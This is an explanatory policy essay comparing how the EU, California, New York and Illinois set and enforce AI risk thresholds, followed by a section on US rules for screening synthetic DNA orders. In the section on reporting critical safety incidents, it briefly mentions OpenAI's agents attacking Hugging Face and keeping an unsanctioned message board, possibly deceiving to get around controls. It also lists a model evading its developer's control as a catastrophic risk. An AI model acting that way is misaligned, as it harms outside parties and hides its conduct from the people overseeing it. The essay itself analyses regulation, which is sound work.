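The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm, if its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds 10²⁵. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later used the 10²⁶ threshold in a state law.

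Developers can estimate compute before they start. For a common type of model, they multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then multiply by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just below the EU level, and a fifth more text would take it over.

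Compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because of this predictability. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year and to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on how dangerous a model is would meet none of these criteria, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and experts may still disagree after months of testing.

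But a more capable model doesn't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably trained the newer and more capable model with fewer operations. OpenAI had found that it could improve a model with less compute by adding training in reasoning after the main run. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered only the weaker one. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or give a finished model more time to work on each problem without adding any training compute.

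The biological threshold in the 2023 order could also cover harmless models. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold, but the amount of computation alone does not show that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

When a law covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because no law then requires anyone to examine it. The EU has a remedy for both mistakes. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above that level does not pose one. In California, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is, so its developer does not have to assess it. The Department of Technology can only recommend that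 the Legislature change the definition.

### What the EU code requires of a developer

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, but it gives little detail about how. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out a procedure. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

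A developer that signs first identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

It then analyses each risk by gathering outside information such as past incidents and forecasts, testing the model, working out how the harm might come about, and estimating its probability and severity. The code allows the estimate to be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate", so it accepts both a Monte Carlo simulation and a verbal rating like Anthropic's.

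The developer must also set acceptance criteria. It defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explains which levels it considers acceptable and why. It must leave a safety margin in case tests miss some of the model's abilities or the safeguards work less well than expected.

The code does not specify how wide the margin must be, and its width can determine whether a developer accepts a risk. Suppose a developer decides that a model is acceptable if it less than doubles novices' chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the central estimate for the core tasks was less than a doubling, but the interval extended above a doubling. A developer that used the central estimate would accept the risk, while one that required the whole interval to be below a doubling would not.

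The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment. It reports its results and reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time of release. It must usually bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

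Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The reviewers of the Kansas laboratory, by contrast, could only publish their objections. The Commission may still find it hard to show that a developer has accepted too much risk. Neither the act nor the code sets a numerical limit, so the Commission would have to show that the developer's reasoning was inadequate.

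### What counts as catastrophic in California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

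The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
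- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These figures define how severe the harm must be, but not how likely it must be. One developer could decide that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is "material", and another could ignore anything below 1 in 20. The Legislature also changed the severity threshold during drafting. An earlier version of the bill set the human toll at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

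The single-incident limit leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but if each theft was a separate incident, none would count as catastrophic.

The act also excludes the risk from information that people could find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This exclusion is reasonable when a model repeats an encyclopaedia article, but less so for the tutoring that the uplift trials were meant to measure. A developer could argue that the act excludes tutoring because the underlying facts are public. The state could reply that advice about one person's failed experiment is not available elsewhere in a similar form.

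### How California enforces a company's own rules

SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the Assembly committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It does require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes legally binding once the company includes it in the framework. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore penalise a company for ignoring its own threshold for biological weapons, but not for openly rewriting that threshold, as Anthropic did in 2026.

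Rules that a company writes for itself can be hard to enforce, and the company may later benefit from any ambiguity in them. In February 2026, for example, *Fortune* reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act on its own for long periods.

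The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The largest EU fine for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits and reduced the penalty to meet opponents' objections.

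They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the categories now require actual harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries and no known damage on the scale of $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had used deception to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' unsanctioned message board might meet that test, but OpenAI could dispute this. If the test was met, the report was due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

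The public also learns less about models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and security, but it means outsiders cannot check assessments of the kind of setting where the Hugging Face attack began.

### New York and Illinois

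New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have set a limit on risk, although a vague one, by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's, so large developers must publish their safety protocols but, as in California, decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

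New York's law gives the state a larger role than California's does in checking risk assessments. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

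Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, and their value will depend on what the auditors can question. The audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 would have checked whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. Such an audit could reveal that a company had skipped a promised test or released a model that exceeded its threshold. But if the company had set its limit at a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the auditor could check only whether it had stayed within that limit. To judge whether 1% was too high, the auditor would need a standard from the legislature or a regulator.

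| | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who checks the assessment | What can happen if it is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, though the Commission can challenge it | The AI Office and, usually, independent evaluators | An order to restrict or withdraw the model, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Nobody has to approve it | Up to $1 million per violation, if the developer misled the public or broke its own framework |
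| New York RAISE Act | The developer | A state office oversees developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

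External auditing goes further than anything SB 53 requires, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that chose an undemanding auditor or ignored a critical report would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. The signatories could show that they intend to keep their commitments by writing them into their published frameworks, because California could then penalise any company that broke them.

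### The cut-off for synthetic DNA orders

The 2023 executive order on AI also covered synthetic DNA, which scientists order from companies by sending them a genetic sequence. It directed federal agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy only from companies that screen orders. Screening means checking orders for dangerous sequences and confirming that customers have a legitimate use for them. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, report that the government had not produced the technical specifications or stress tests for screening by the time Trump revoked the order.

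The government issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA. An institution that violates the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

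The figure of 50 does not appear to come from a risk estimate. Draft federal guidance in 2009 proposed a threshold of 200. Some commenters thought 200 was too short, and others thought it had no scientific basis. Epstein and colleagues write that the government agreed it was arbitrary. Under the final guidance in 2010, companies were to screen every order of double-stranded DNA, but only for dangerous sequences at least 200 units long.

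When the government sought comments again in 2020, most respondents wanted to detect shorter sequences. HHS, the federal health department, recorded "no clear consensus" on the length, although several respondents suggested 40 to 50 nucleotides. Others thought 200 was enough and wanted a cost-benefit analysis before any change. HHS cited these comments to explain its revisions, but its summary does not estimate how much any length would reduce the chance of an attack. The government adopted 50 in its 2023 guidance and kept it in 2026.

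An invented example shows what a cost-benefit analysis would have needed. Respondents said that screening cost about $15 an order, mainly because highly trained staff had to examine possible matches. Suppose that a lower cut-off adds $5 to each of a million orders a year, and that a successful attack would cost $10 billion. The change is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of an attack by at least

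$5 million / $10 billion = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, but officials could have asked experts whether the true figure was likely to be above or below it. Their answers would have given the cut-off some connection to the risk.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's political support to other factors, namely national security concerns in both parties, backing from industry and biosecurity incidents. A rule can still be sensible without a risk estimate if it is cheap and closes an obvious gap, but officials then have no estimate to help them decide when to change the cut-off.

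### Checking the screeners

The cut-off has a weak basis, but the government can check whether companies apply it. The 2024 rules relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and verify the screening services that suppliers use. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to defeat their controls, and can count how many test orders a screener misses. Nobody can make a similar count of the catastrophes that a developer's AI safety framework has prevented.

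NIST first has to write usable standards. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that the previous rules were due to change on 13 October to require companies to recognise dangerous sequences by what they do, not only by what they resemble. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not published the guidance it had promised. The new policy gives NIST much more work, but funding for it is uncertain.

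*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, gives the views of three biosecurity specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought a fixed length left a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter DNA in other ways and that the policy does not cover machines already in use.

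The largest gap is that privately funded buyers can still use suppliers that do not screen orders. Jason Gammack, who heads a synthetic DNA company, calls the industry's arrangement "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Responsible companies pay for screening and sometimes refuse an order, so they may lose business to competitors that do not screen. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory. NTI also supports legislation and wants to combine two bills before Congress into one that covers every supplier.

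### Disclosure without a numerical limit

The best argument for requiring developers to disclose risk assessments, without setting a limit on the risk, is that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model meets such a limit. If a law banned any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, developers would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute by factors of ten or more. Developers would also have a strong reason to choose favourable assumptions, as DHS did for the Kansas laboratory, so officials could enforce the limit precisely and still learn little about the danger.

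Disclosure can help officials learn what a sensible limit would be. They can compare companies' methods, see which warnings came before an incident and require the better practices later. Companies can also change their tests as models improve, without waiting for a new law. California's Legislature noted that leading developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough. SB 53 at least requires the less forthcoming companies to publish something, and its whistleblower protections make it riskier to publish false information.

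Disclosure requirements are also easier to enact than stricter duties, so they are more likely to produce information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, while SB 53 passed after legislators weakened it.

Critics object that these laws let companies certify themselves. Under SB 53, a developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and writes the public summary. It can also leave out details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify what it removed.

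The duty to follow one's own framework can penalise a careful company, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose that company A promises not to release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and company B promises only to "consider" the risk. If A releases a model that it rates at 1 in 5,000, it breaks its framework and may have to pay a penalty. If B considers the risk of a model that it rates at 1 in 500 and releases the model anyway, it complies, although that model is ten times as dangerous as A's.

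Public criticism may discourage this, because customers and journalists can see that B has promised almost nothing. But the people best able to judge a framework are often competitors or researchers who have no power to change it, and few customers will choose a chatbot based on its risk assessment.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem without setting a limit themselves by requiring every developer to state the probability of catastrophe it is willing to accept, the evidence that its model is below that level, and how the result changes under a critic's assumptions. The figures would be rough, and some companies would present guesses as measurements. But B would have to state how much risk it accepts in order to comply, and a regulator would have something specific to reject. The EU has a regulator with that power but lets developers describe risk in words. California has no such regulator.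 Its Department of Technology must begin an annual review by January 2027, but that review covers which models and companies fall under the act, not the quality of their assessments.
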